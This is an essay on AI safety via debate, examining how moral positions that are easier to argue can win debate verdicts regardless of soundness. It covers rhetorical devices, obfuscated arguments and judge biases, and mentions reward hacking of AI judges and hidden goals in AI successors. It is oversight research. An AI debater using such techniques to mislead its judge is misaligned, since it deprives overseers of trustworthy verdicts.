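# Unequal ease of argument between moral positions and its effect on AI debate verdicts

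## What it means for a moral position to be easier to argue

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions they cannot settle unaided, including moral ones. Some moral positions can be argued persuasively in a few sentences, while others need a chain of unfamiliar premises or reach a conclusion most people find wrong. A debater who has to defend one of these harder positions may lose for reasons unrelated to its merits.

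Take a hospital with too few ventilators. May its doctors withdraw one from a patient who still needs it and give it to someone with a better chance of surviving? With 100 words to spend, a debater against withdrawal could write:

> Maria is 61 and has been on the ventilator for nine days. This morning she was awake and squeezed her daughter's hand. A doctor wants to take the machine away and give it to a man downstairs because he has a better score on a chart. The staff will sedate her, and she will die in the bed where they promised to look after her. If a stranger unplugged her, we would call it killing. A hospital may decide who gets a free machine, but it may not take one from a patient who is using it and needs it to live, so Maria should stay on hers.

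A debater for withdrawal has the same 100 words:

> In a shortage, the hospital should review every ventilator patient on a schedule and move machines to the patients most likely to survive with one. Arriving first is luck and gives nobody a stronger claim. A patient with a poor outlook may use a machine for three weeks when three others could have recovered on it in turn. Those three die too, and nobody records a decision about them. Everyone accepts that a hospital may decline to start treatment on these grounds. Stopping treatment differs only in timing, which doesn't matter morally, so the hospital may also stop treatment on the same grounds.

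The case against withdrawal has a victim the reader can picture and a conclusion the reader probably held already. To accept the case for withdrawal, the reader must grant that arriving first gives a patient no claim to treatment, that the deaths of unidentified people count as much as Maria's, and that stopping treatment is morally no different from not starting it. The case also assumes that doctors can predict survival well and without bias, which there was no room to defend. A reader who doubts any one of these premises can reject the whole argument.

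None of this makes the case against withdrawal wrong. On Oxford's Uehiro blog, AI personas debated a similar question and voted four to two for a lottery over a scheme that its supporters thought would save more lives. A persona in the role of a Catholic bioethicist objected that active withdrawal came too close to intentional killing, which is roughly Maria's argument. But in a second debate, the consequentialist persona changed sides because of lawsuits, lost public trust, and the toll on staff who have to withdraw ventilators. These reasons also count against withdrawal, and they are neither vivid nor quick to explain.

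### How an AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the procedure in five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each plays only to raise its own chance of winning.

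"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments instead of covering every consideration. The hope is that when both debaters are strong, the path they take is evidence about the whole tree.

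Debate would mainly be used in training, where a model plays both sides many times and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, the model can stop at step 2 and give its answer. Debaters in the original design choose what to argue for, so on moral questions training will push a model towards whichever position tends to win before that judge. If a position wins because it is easier to argue, the trained model will recommend it even when no debate takes place.

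Researchers usually compare AI debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and no opponent replies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison, at first with human experts instead of AI systems. Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In a debate, two experts who had read the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and both could quote short passages from it. In a consultancy, a single expert with twice the space per turn defended an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared.

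### Why put moral questions to it

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects people to want AI help with ethics because a world transformed by AI will keep raising cases that their existing concepts don't cover. He mentions early decisions about space settlement and global governance. He also thinks ethics is unusually hard to supervise because it never provides empirical feedback, and philosophers can agree without being right. The tools he lists include scalable oversight, a family of supervision methods that includes AI debate. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, and gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The post also identifies the inability to verify those answers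 as the biggest obstacle.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell explained why debate might suit such questions better than asking people what they think. A direct answer reflects fast judgment and the biases that come with it. They wanted the answer a person would give with unlimited time and knowledge, and with those biases pointed out, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They also recognized that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since developers could train directly on one if it existed, and that without one there is no way to tell whether debate got the answer right.

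Researchers are still working on the proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model by debate on mathematics problems and found that it learned to exploit its AI judge less than a model trained without an opponent. They chose mathematics because they could check the answers. They list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need a method like theirs.

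### The assumption about lies

AI debate rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with two people arguing over a picture the judge cannot see. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and the opponent can pick the spot where it fits worst. Formal results support the claim for idealised judges who never err, as the next section explains. Irving and colleagues left the claim about human judges to be tested by experiment.

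On a moral question, neither debater need be lying, which weakens the assumption behind debate that an honest debater has an advantage over a dishonest one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025), which reports debates on 145 mostly moral questions, points out that a false claim is a lie only if the speaker disbelieves it. A debater sincerely convinced of a wrong position could defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, and the advantage would disappear.

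In the ventilator case, it may be hard to find a false statement. Maria did squeeze her daughter's hand, and the three patients without a machine did die. The debaters disagree about how much each fact should count, and no single fact, like the pixel, can be revealed at the end to settle that. Irving and colleagues also concede that a debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgments require a person to combine several. If considerations add up, a debater can summarise them and let the opponent attack the sum, but it is unclear whether that works when they combine in some other way, as moral considerations often seem to.

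Moral questions also have no answer key. Michael and colleagues could report 84% accuracy because readers of the stories had already established the right answers. Nobody can calculate such a figure for debates about ventilators. A moral position is sound if all the relevant reasons, taken together, support it, including those a short debate leaves out. This definition leaves open what such support would mean if there are no moral facts.

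### Where ease comes from

Ease of advocacy is how likely a position is to persuade a given judge in a given format when both debaters are equally skilled, setting aside whether the position is right and what the judge believed beforehand. Positions on non-moral questions can also differ in ease of advocacy. In the one experiment of the 2018 proposal, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, and the liar won mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, offers a likely reason. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so they could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which is the best way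 to show that a digit is not an 8.

A moral position is most obviously easier to argue when its conclusion is intuitive. People show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether it follows from the premises. A judge who has only a prior can lean 60 to 40 against withdrawal and still weigh both arguments fairly, but a judge with belief bias also marks down the reasoning for withdrawal because of its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried about this, and noted that a debater's case may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

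A position is also easier to argue when its argument is short. If a judge accepts each of four independent premises with a probability of 80%, the judge accepts all four only 41% of the time. AI judges may also follow long arguments less well. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared language models' rankings of the arguments in online debates with the rankings of a formal model of which arguments support or attack which. With plain instructions, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the next-to-longest quarter and 0.24 for the longest. These correlations don't show that long arguments are at a disadvantage, because a judge who follows an argument poorly might as easily overrate it as underrate it.

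Unfamiliar premises are also a problem for the debater, because a language model may not produce them. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by human writers and language models on 195 New York Times debate questions. Among the main arguments, 65.3% of the humans' and 3.4% of the models' appeared only once within a debate. A position whose best defence is an uncommon one may therefore be argued less well, even when the same model argues both sides.

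A position can also be easier to argue because it is emotionally vivid. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, which should be enough to win under the rules, but the judge still believes the convincing one. Numbers seldom affect people as strongly. Bentham's Bulldog observes that people neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture it, and the three patients who never got a ventilator are a small example. Emotion may not always worsen judgment, though. Irving and colleagues cite an experiment in which strong negative emotion reduced belief bias, and Irving and Askell left open whether people judge calm debates better than heated ones.

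The debate format can also make one side easier to argue. When the debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment spoke in turn, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second in every pairing of models but one. The burden of proof can favour one side too. Under the 2018 rules, a debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, which helps the side attacking a chain of four premises much more than the side defending it. Length limits also matter. In early trials without them, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic, whose job was to find fault with a solution, wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time because the judge favoured longer replies. A long text can therefore help a debater even where a long chain of reasoning hurts, and a debater who can make their case in two sentences can use the rest of the word limit to talk about Maria's daughter.

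### Four explanations for a lopsided record

Suppose the debater against withdrawal wins 78 debates out of 100. This may be because the position is sound, because it is easier to argue, because the judges believed it before reading the debates, or because the better debaters happened to argue for it.

Debater skill is the simplest to deal with. Side-swapping means repeating a debate with the debaters' positions exchanged, and a stronger debater will tend to win from both sides. In 2025, Carro and colleagues had four models argue both positions against one another, partly because they suspected that some positions are "intrinsically easier to defend". OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates. Swapping stops such a model from inflating the record of one position, but it doesn't correct for ease, since whichever debater is assigned Maria's side also gets its advantage.

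Researchers isolate the judge's prior by asking for a verdict before and after the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did this with factual claims about science and technology, and arranged the questions so that about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy stayed about the same with consultancy. The same approach works for contested issues with no answer key. *MillStone* (2025) recorded the positions of nine language models without any arguments and then with them. For eight of the nine, a single argument shifted the model's position by more than 50% on at least one issue.

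A record of verdicts is easy to misread without that first verdict. In the 2025 experiment, the judge picked the same position in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, depending on the format, regardless of who was arguing. Carro and colleagues attributed this largely to the judge's prior beliefs, but the same pattern would appear if that position were easier to argue or if it were sounder.

Ease is harder to pull apart from soundness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, managed it for detective stories. They generated debates over who committed a crime, then rewrote one side's speeches with a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a fallacy. Sometimes they gave the device to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. With 369 human judges, they fitted the model

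logit P(judge picks side A) = α + βX,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, and X is 1 if side A has the device, −1 if side B has it and 0 if neither does. Whatever else favours side A on average, such as the evidence or the speaking order, goes into α. What the device adds goes into β. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the device, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. They had kept only those rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary piece of rhetoric might do less.

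| Possible cause of the record | Comparison that isolates it | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Debater skill | Side-swapping | Carro and colleagues, 2025 |
| Judge's prior | A verdict before the debate and another after it | Carro and colleagues, 2026; *MillStone* |
| Ease of advocacy | The same presentation given to one side, then to the other | Liu and colleagues |
| Soundness | Verdicts checked against an answer key | Michael and colleagues, for reading questions; nobody, for moral ones |

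Once researchers have balanced skill and allowed for the prior, any remaining excess of wins for one position still reflects both ease and soundness. Liu and colleagues' design would work for testing vividness in the ventilator case. An experimenter could give the three waiting patients names and families, reduce Maria to a score on a chart, and measure how much the verdicts change. The moral reasons would be the same, so the change would measure the effect of vividness alone. The same method would not work for the length of the argument, because nobody can cut the case for withdrawal down to one premise without removing some of the reasons for it.

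## Theory: when a limited debate favours the easier side

The case for AI debate rests partly on a theorem, and where its conditions hold, ease of advocacy makes no difference to the verdict. To prove the theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a question and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. H's running time can grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

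What such a judge can decide depends on how many statements it reads. With none, H answers alone, and the questions within its reach form the class P. If one debater, Alice, may offer a statement x, the judge can also handle NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies them. If Bob may reply with y, the answer is yes when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, when Alice has some opening statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". Once the number of statements may itself grow polynomially with the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a quick judge so that optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. The proof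 takes two lines, because computer scientists already knew how to write every such problem in this alternating form.

Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes shows why a judge can evaluate a whole tree of arguments by following one path through it. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173, and the judge cannot count them. Alice has to split her total, so she reports 97 primes below 512, which is correct, and 76 from 512 to 1,023, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits that half, Bob again points to the part with the error, and after ten splits in all they reach a single number that Alice has misclassified. The judge checks only that number. The judge can trust the branches that were not explored because Bob would have chosen one of them if he had found a bigger weakness there. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had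 no false half to point to.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) strengthens the result. It shows that for any problem a polynomial-length debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only an amount of the debate that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, that they have enough moves to reach a claim the judge can check, and that the judge checks it reliably. Each assumption is less likely to hold for moral questions, often to the disadvantage of the position that is harder to argue.

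### When the debate ends too soon

Irving and colleagues illustrate the effect of a length limit with two small game trees. Max wants a high final number and Min wants a low one. Max moves first, going left or right. On the left, Min chooses between 7 and 2. On the right, Min chooses between a fixed number and a branch where Max picks 5 or 1. The fixed number is 4 in one tree and 10 in the other. The debaters are arguing about whether the game is worth at most 4 under perfect play.

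The claim is true in the tree with the 4. Min would take the 2 on the left, and on the right would take the 4 to stop Max from getting the 5, so Max goes right and the value is 4. In the tree with the 10, Min would let Max have the 5 rather than the 10, so the value is 5 and the claim is false.

Suppose the debate stops after two moves. In the tree with the 4, Min can still prove the claim by playing to the 2 or the 4. In the tree with the 10, Max goes right, Min moves into the unfinished branch, and the debate ends before Max can pick the 5. A judge who must name a winner has to guess that branch's value. If the judge guesses 3, Min wins with a false claim.

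The ventilator debate could end at the same point. The debater for withdrawal argues that a hospital may stop treatment for the same reasons it may decline to start it. The opponent objects that no patient would then be safe, because doctors could unplug anybody as soon as someone healthier arrived. The first debater can reply that under a fixed review schedule, patients know when the hospital will reassess them and keep their ventilators until then. If the debate reaches its limit before that reply, the judge has heard an alarming objection and no answer to it. A cut-off favours whichever side the judge's guess favours, and on a moral question that guess will usually be the judge's intuition.

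As a remedy, Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by successfully arguing that the question cannot be settled within the limit. In the tree with the 10, Max can do this by playing to the unfinished branch and stopping there, since Min could have avoided that branch only by choosing the 10, which is worse for Min. They also imagine a 100-move debate about who would win a game of Go. Alice predicts that 100 moves won't settle it. She and Bob then play, and Bob refutes her if he wins within the limit, so he tries to win quickly while she tries to hold out. A debater gets no credit for merely admitting ignorance, because otherwise a debater could do so on every question.

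The vacation example is a closer comparison than Go, because ethics has no rules that determine when an argument is over. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that escapes this objection. A capable debater could likewise argue that saving three strangers and keeping a promise to Maria are too dissimilar to compare, and could say the same about most other moral questions that people find hard. Irving and colleagues warn that the best strategy might be to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice a model that constantly pleaded ignorance, but they might not notice one that answered confidently when it should have pleaded ignorance. A verdict of "unsettled" would also favour keeping the promise, because Maria keeps the machine if the hospital takes no action.

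Irving and colleagues suggest detecting debates that stop too early by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, the debate has not converged, and its verdict depends on who spoke last.

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows, in a simple case, that even the best rules cannot eliminate errors from a debate that is too short. A listener has to choose between two outcomes. Five considerations bear on the choice, all with equal weight, and the right outcome is the one that at least three of them support. Both debaters know all five and neither can lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments. There are 32 possible combinations of considerations for and against each outcome. If only one debater speaks and the listener accepts any two favourable points as sufficient, the listener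 errs in 10 of the 32. Under the best possible rule, one debater makes a point and the other replies, and the rule specifies beforehand which replies defeat which points. The listener still errs in three combinations. With time for three arguments, the listener could avoid error by asking one debater for three favourable points.

Under that best rule, a first speaker supported by two of the five considerations wins if those are the first and second or the third and fourth, and loses with any other pair. A first speaker supported by three loses only if those are the first, third and fifth. So one position can be easier to argue for than another with the same amount of support, even when no debater lies, nobody appeals to emotion and the listener follows the best available rule. Real moral reasons also differ in weight and in how long they take to explain, and Glazer and Rubinstein's model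 leaves out both differences.

### The judge at the last step

In the theorem, the verdict depends on a single check at the end, which H always gets right. OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters had the same structure. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes rules under which the debaters pick one disputed objection, argue about it in a new round of a few hundred characters, and repeat this until they reach a depth limit. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This stopped dishonest debaters from dodging questions, but it also gave great weight to one narrow judgment.

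When the debate is about ethics, that narrow judgment is often a moral one, such as whether arriving first gives a patient any claim to a ventilator. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, raise this problem for AI safety research, where many tasks also lack clear criteria for success. They point out that current oversight protocols, including debate, assume that one person can correctly judge each piece of a divided task. But experts will disagree about some pieces. Dividing the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider how often this happens an open question.

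Belief bias pushes the judge's errors towards conclusions that already seem believable. The standard test uses syllogisms, and *Intuitive Logic Revisited* includes two that use made-up words as middle terms. One argues that if no ice creams are vons and some vons are hot, then some ice creams are not hot. This is invalid, because the premises allow every ice cream to be hot. The other argues, validly, that if no expensive things are mets and some mets are diamonds, then some diamonds are not expensive. People are more likely to accept a believable conclusion like the one about ice cream than an unbelievable one like the one about diamonds. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that participants in a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues wrongly accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected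 some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. If moral arguments work similarly, the intuitive side gains more from having its bad arguments accepted than the other side loses from having its good ones rejected.

An AI judge may not be much better than a human one. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 language models, and most did better when logic and intuition agreed than when they conflicted. But the models were better at judging whether a conclusion followed than whether it was plausible, the reverse of the human tendency.

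Psychologists disagree about why people do this, and the explanation matters for debate. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reviews several accounts. On the selective scrutiny account, people accept arguments for believable conclusions without much thought and examine other arguments carefully. Such a judge would test each premise of the case for withdrawal and accept Maria's case with little scrutiny, but an opponent could help by pointing out what the judge had skipped. On the misinterpreted necessity account, people rely on belief only when the premises are consistent with the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Few moral arguments guarantee their conclusions, so the judge's belief would decide most moral debates.

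Debaters also choose where the debate goes. Suppose a judge is right about 95 of the 100 claims on which a debate could end. If the debate ended on one at random, the judge would err 5% of the time. But a debater who knows the judge's five mistakes will try to reach one of them every time, and a position that conflicts with the judge's intuitions gives the opponent more such mistakes to aim for. Irving and colleagues infer from their theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. A judge could be above it for one side's premises and below it for the other's. Irving and colleagues concede that someone could reasonably expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments".

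Giving the judge more time may not be enough. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), freelancers judged a language model's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After researching the questions online, they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The experiment didn't involve a debate, in which an opponent might have directed the participants to the evidence they missed. Recchia and colleagues also caution that it provides little evidence about stronger oversight methods.

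### Reasons that have to be weighed together

Even an unbiased judge with plenty of time hears only one line of argument. That can be enough when the overall value is just the sum of the separate considerations. If the extra survivors count for +6, the wrong done to Maria for −4 and the loss of public trust for −3, the total is −1. A debater for withdrawal who claims the total is +1 must have made at least one entry too favourable. The opponent can point to that entry, just as Bob points to the wrong half of the primes.

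But suppose the considerations interact. The promise to Maria may lose much of its force if the hospital told every patient about the reviews on admission. A loss of trust may matter much less if the policy saves many lives than if it saves few. Two debaters could then agree on every consideration taken separately and disagree only about their combined weight, so neither could point to a wrong entry.

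Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported a related difficulty from experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were each correct but misleading in combination, and the honest debater, who had to challenge one of them, could not win. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round, asking which side's overall answer was better given all the answers so far, so that an honest debater could challenge the inference from the claims to the overall answer. This helps on a physics problem, because the debaters can break the inference into smaller steps. In the ventilator debate, the added question would be whether the hospital should withdraw the machine given the agreed facts and considerations, which is the question the debate began with.

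The choice of framework can also largely decide a debate before the arguments are weighed. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were true within that breakdown. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the other side's framework than when they presented their own. Barnes and colleagues therefore had both debaters move simultaneously, each building a case and attacking the other's. This gives both sides an equal opportunity, but it can't make their frameworks equally familiar. Most people have practice with the question "May the hospital take something from a patient who needs it?" but have never considered "Which rule for sharing machines would patients do best under?"

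### The arithmetic of long arguments

Suppose that every step of an argument is necessary and that the judge accepts each one independently with probability 0.95. The judge then accepts a 3-step case with probability 0.95³, or 0.86, and a 12-step case with probability 0.95¹², or 0.54. If each step independently has a 0.99 probability of being true, the 12-step case has a 0.89 probability of being correct, well above the 0.54 probability that the judge accepts it.

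| Steps | Judge accepts the whole case | What the case deserves | Range of acceptance without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.40 to 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0 to 0.95 |

The judge is too sceptical about each step by only four percentage points, but over 12 steps the shortfall grows to 35. By the 14th step the judge is more likely to reject the case than accept it, although the case would need 69 steps before it was more likely to be wrong than right. Some discount for length may be rational, but these numbers don't justify one this large. (The rows of the table are not opponents in a single debate, since two contradictory conclusions cannot both be 0.89 likely or more.)

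Honest arguments can easily be this long. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, two honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. At the most detailed level, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. If a judge accepts each of 30 independent steps with probability 0.99, the probability of accepting the whole argument is 0.74. With a probability of 0.95 per step, it is 0.21.

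The calculation assumes that accepting one step makes the judge neither more nor less likely to accept the next, and that the truth of one step carries no information about the truth of the others. If the steps are not independent in this way, the probability of accepting all of them is the probability of accepting the first, times the probability of accepting the second given the first, and so on. At one extreme, five judges in every hundred reject all consequentialist reasoning and the other 95 accept all of it. The probability that a judge accepts a 12-step consequentialist case is then 0.95, the same as for a one-step case. At the other extreme, five judges in every hundred reject each step, but no judge rejects more than one, and the probability drops to 1 − 12 × 0.05 = 0.40. Premises drawn from a single moral theory are probably closer to the first extreme, in which case 0.54 is too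 low for them. An argument that draws on several theories may do worse.

The figure of 0.54 also holds only if the opponent can tell which step this judge will reject. An opponent who chose a step at random would succeed only 5% of the time. So when judges undervalue sound steps, better debaters increase the penalty for length.

Under the 2018 rules, offering a backup argument can lower a debater's chance of winning, because a single exposed flaw loses the debate. Suppose a position has two separate 12-step arguments, each accepted with probability 0.54. The probability that the judge would accept at least one is 0.79, but a debater who offered both would have to keep the judge's agreement through all 24 steps, which happens with probability 0.29. Irving and colleagues recognise that their rule suits deductive arguments better than a strong case assembled from weak evidence. They suggest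 that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

Debaters' stated confidence needs careful scoring, because a simple win-or-lose rule can reward exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If the judge rewards the better prediction, a debater who states 99.99% will beat an honest one who states 98% in 98% of cases. They replaced wins and losses with a scoring rule under which accurate probabilities score highest on average. Such a rule needs an outcome to score against, and for a moral premise the only outcome available may be the judge's own opinion.

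### Flaws that neither debater can find

A bad argument can also survive because it is long. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

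Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know to be composite although nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress towards factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. Their physics examples worried them more, because the dishonest arguments there looked much like honest ones.

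A debater can defend any false conclusion F by choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claiming both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and the debater needn't know which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error. The independence assumption can also fail badly here. A judge who treated the claims as independent, each with a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true, would calculate a 37% probability that all of them are true, when the correct probability is zero.

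The difficulty arises when the debaters have limited computing power. Perfect players would know where the error was, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the difficulty as forcing the honest debater to solve an intractable problem to win, and offers a protocol that avoids this for sufficiently stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters limited in this way, the original procedure could be trusted only for problems in MA. These are problems for which a debater can write out a complete proof of manageable length that a quick, randomised checker can verify. MA is thought to be far smaller than PSPACE.

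A moral argument of this kind might begin with the claim that a hospital may reassign a patient's ventilator after 21 days without improvement. If 21 days is acceptable, then so is 20, because one day can't make the difference between a permissible act and a wrong one. If 20 is acceptable, so is 19. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that the hospital may take the ventilator from someone who arrived this morning. The opponent is sure that this is wrong but can't name the day on which it becomes wrong. The comparison with RSA-2048 isn't exact, because one of the two claims about its factors is definitely false, while it is debatable whether any single step in the ventilator argument is false.

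Whether length helps or hurts therefore depends on what the judge does when nobody finds a flaw. In the 2019 experiments, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show what was wrong with it, which rewards obfuscation. If the judge instead distrusts long arguments by default, obfuscators lose, but so do honest debaters whose arguments are long. A judge who scrutinises selectively might well trust a long argument by default when its conclusion is welcome and demand proof of every step when it is unwelcome, in which case length would hurt only the harder position.

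The most recent theory, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes the distrust explicit. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob may challenge one of them, or he can win by showing that her case is too sensitive to errors in them. Suppose Alice needs a majority of 99 published papers to support her, and she claims that two thirds do. If most of them actually don't, then about a quarter of the papers she cites must be misreported, and Bob has a good chance of finding one by checking a few at random. If she claims only 50, a single error overturns the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues think it natural to penalise the second kind of claim, since people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments all being correct.

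Their measure of sensitivity, ρ, is 4 for the two-thirds majority. For a chain of 12 necessary steps it is 12, the highest possible value for 12 sub-claims. If the rules capped sensitivity at 4, a debater whose only available case was that chain would lose even if every step were true. Li and colleagues prove that if the best way of breaking up a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, however clever, needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flaw. A cap on sensitivity would keep out obfuscated arguments, but it would also put a moral position that depends on a single chain of unfamiliar premises at a disadvantage to one with many independent sources of support.

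### Support that overlaps

When a position has many sources of support, the judge has to combine them correctly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to do this when the sources are correlated. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so that accepting the parts settles the whole, but evidence doesn't combine so simply. In their example, an AI system produces ten papers, each giving some reason to think that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the judge treats the papers as independent, the risk looks low. But if all ten rely on the same unproved theory of how AI systems behave, the risk could be much higher, even though none of the papers contains a mistake.

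The same thing can happen with moral intuitions. The debater against withdrawal could describe ten patients like Maria, and the judge could feel each time that taking the ventilator would be wrong. If each reaction were independent evidence and doubled the odds that withdrawal is wrong, ten of them would multiply the odds by 1,024. If they all came from one general aversion to taking things away from people, the ten together might justify little more than a single doubling. The opponent cannot refute the cases one by one, because the judge does have each reaction. The opponent has to show that the cases overlap, which requires an argument about where moral intuitions come from that is hard to fit into 100 words.

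Bowkis and colleagues add that overlap can be hard to see even for someone looking for it, because findings can be dependent as a group even if no two of them are correlated. Reducing the evidence to a few key items would make it easier to combine, but the judge would have to trust whoever picked the items, and in a debate with a word limit the debaters pick them.

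## Experiments on human readers and deliberating groups

Psychologists were studying lopsided arguments decades before anyone proposed AI debate, and much of their evidence comes from mock juries. Unlike the judge of an AI debate, jurors argue as well as decide, and they can see what the other jurors think. But researchers can record each juror's verdict before the discussion, so each juror's prior is known.

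### Juries that award more than their members wanted

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, recruited 3,048 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 mock juries of about six. Jurors first judged a punitive damages case alone, then discussed it and agreed on a verdict as a jury. In 21% of cases, the verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any member had given alone.

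This first report, from 1999, described the result as polarisation, with discussion making large awards larger and small awards smaller. *Deliberating About Dollars*, the version of the study that Schkade and colleagues published in 2000, reported that a jury's dollar award was systematically higher than the median of its members' private figures. They called this a severity shift. But when juries rated how severely the defendant deserved punishment, on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

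Schkade and colleagues explained the dollar result by a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that jurors who argue for a higher award have an automatic advantage over those who argue for a lower one. For example, once a jury agrees that a large company behaved badly, one juror might say that $100,000 is nothing to such a company and won't deter anybody. A juror who thinks $100,000 is enough has to explain why, and has no obvious reason to give for choosing that sum over any other.

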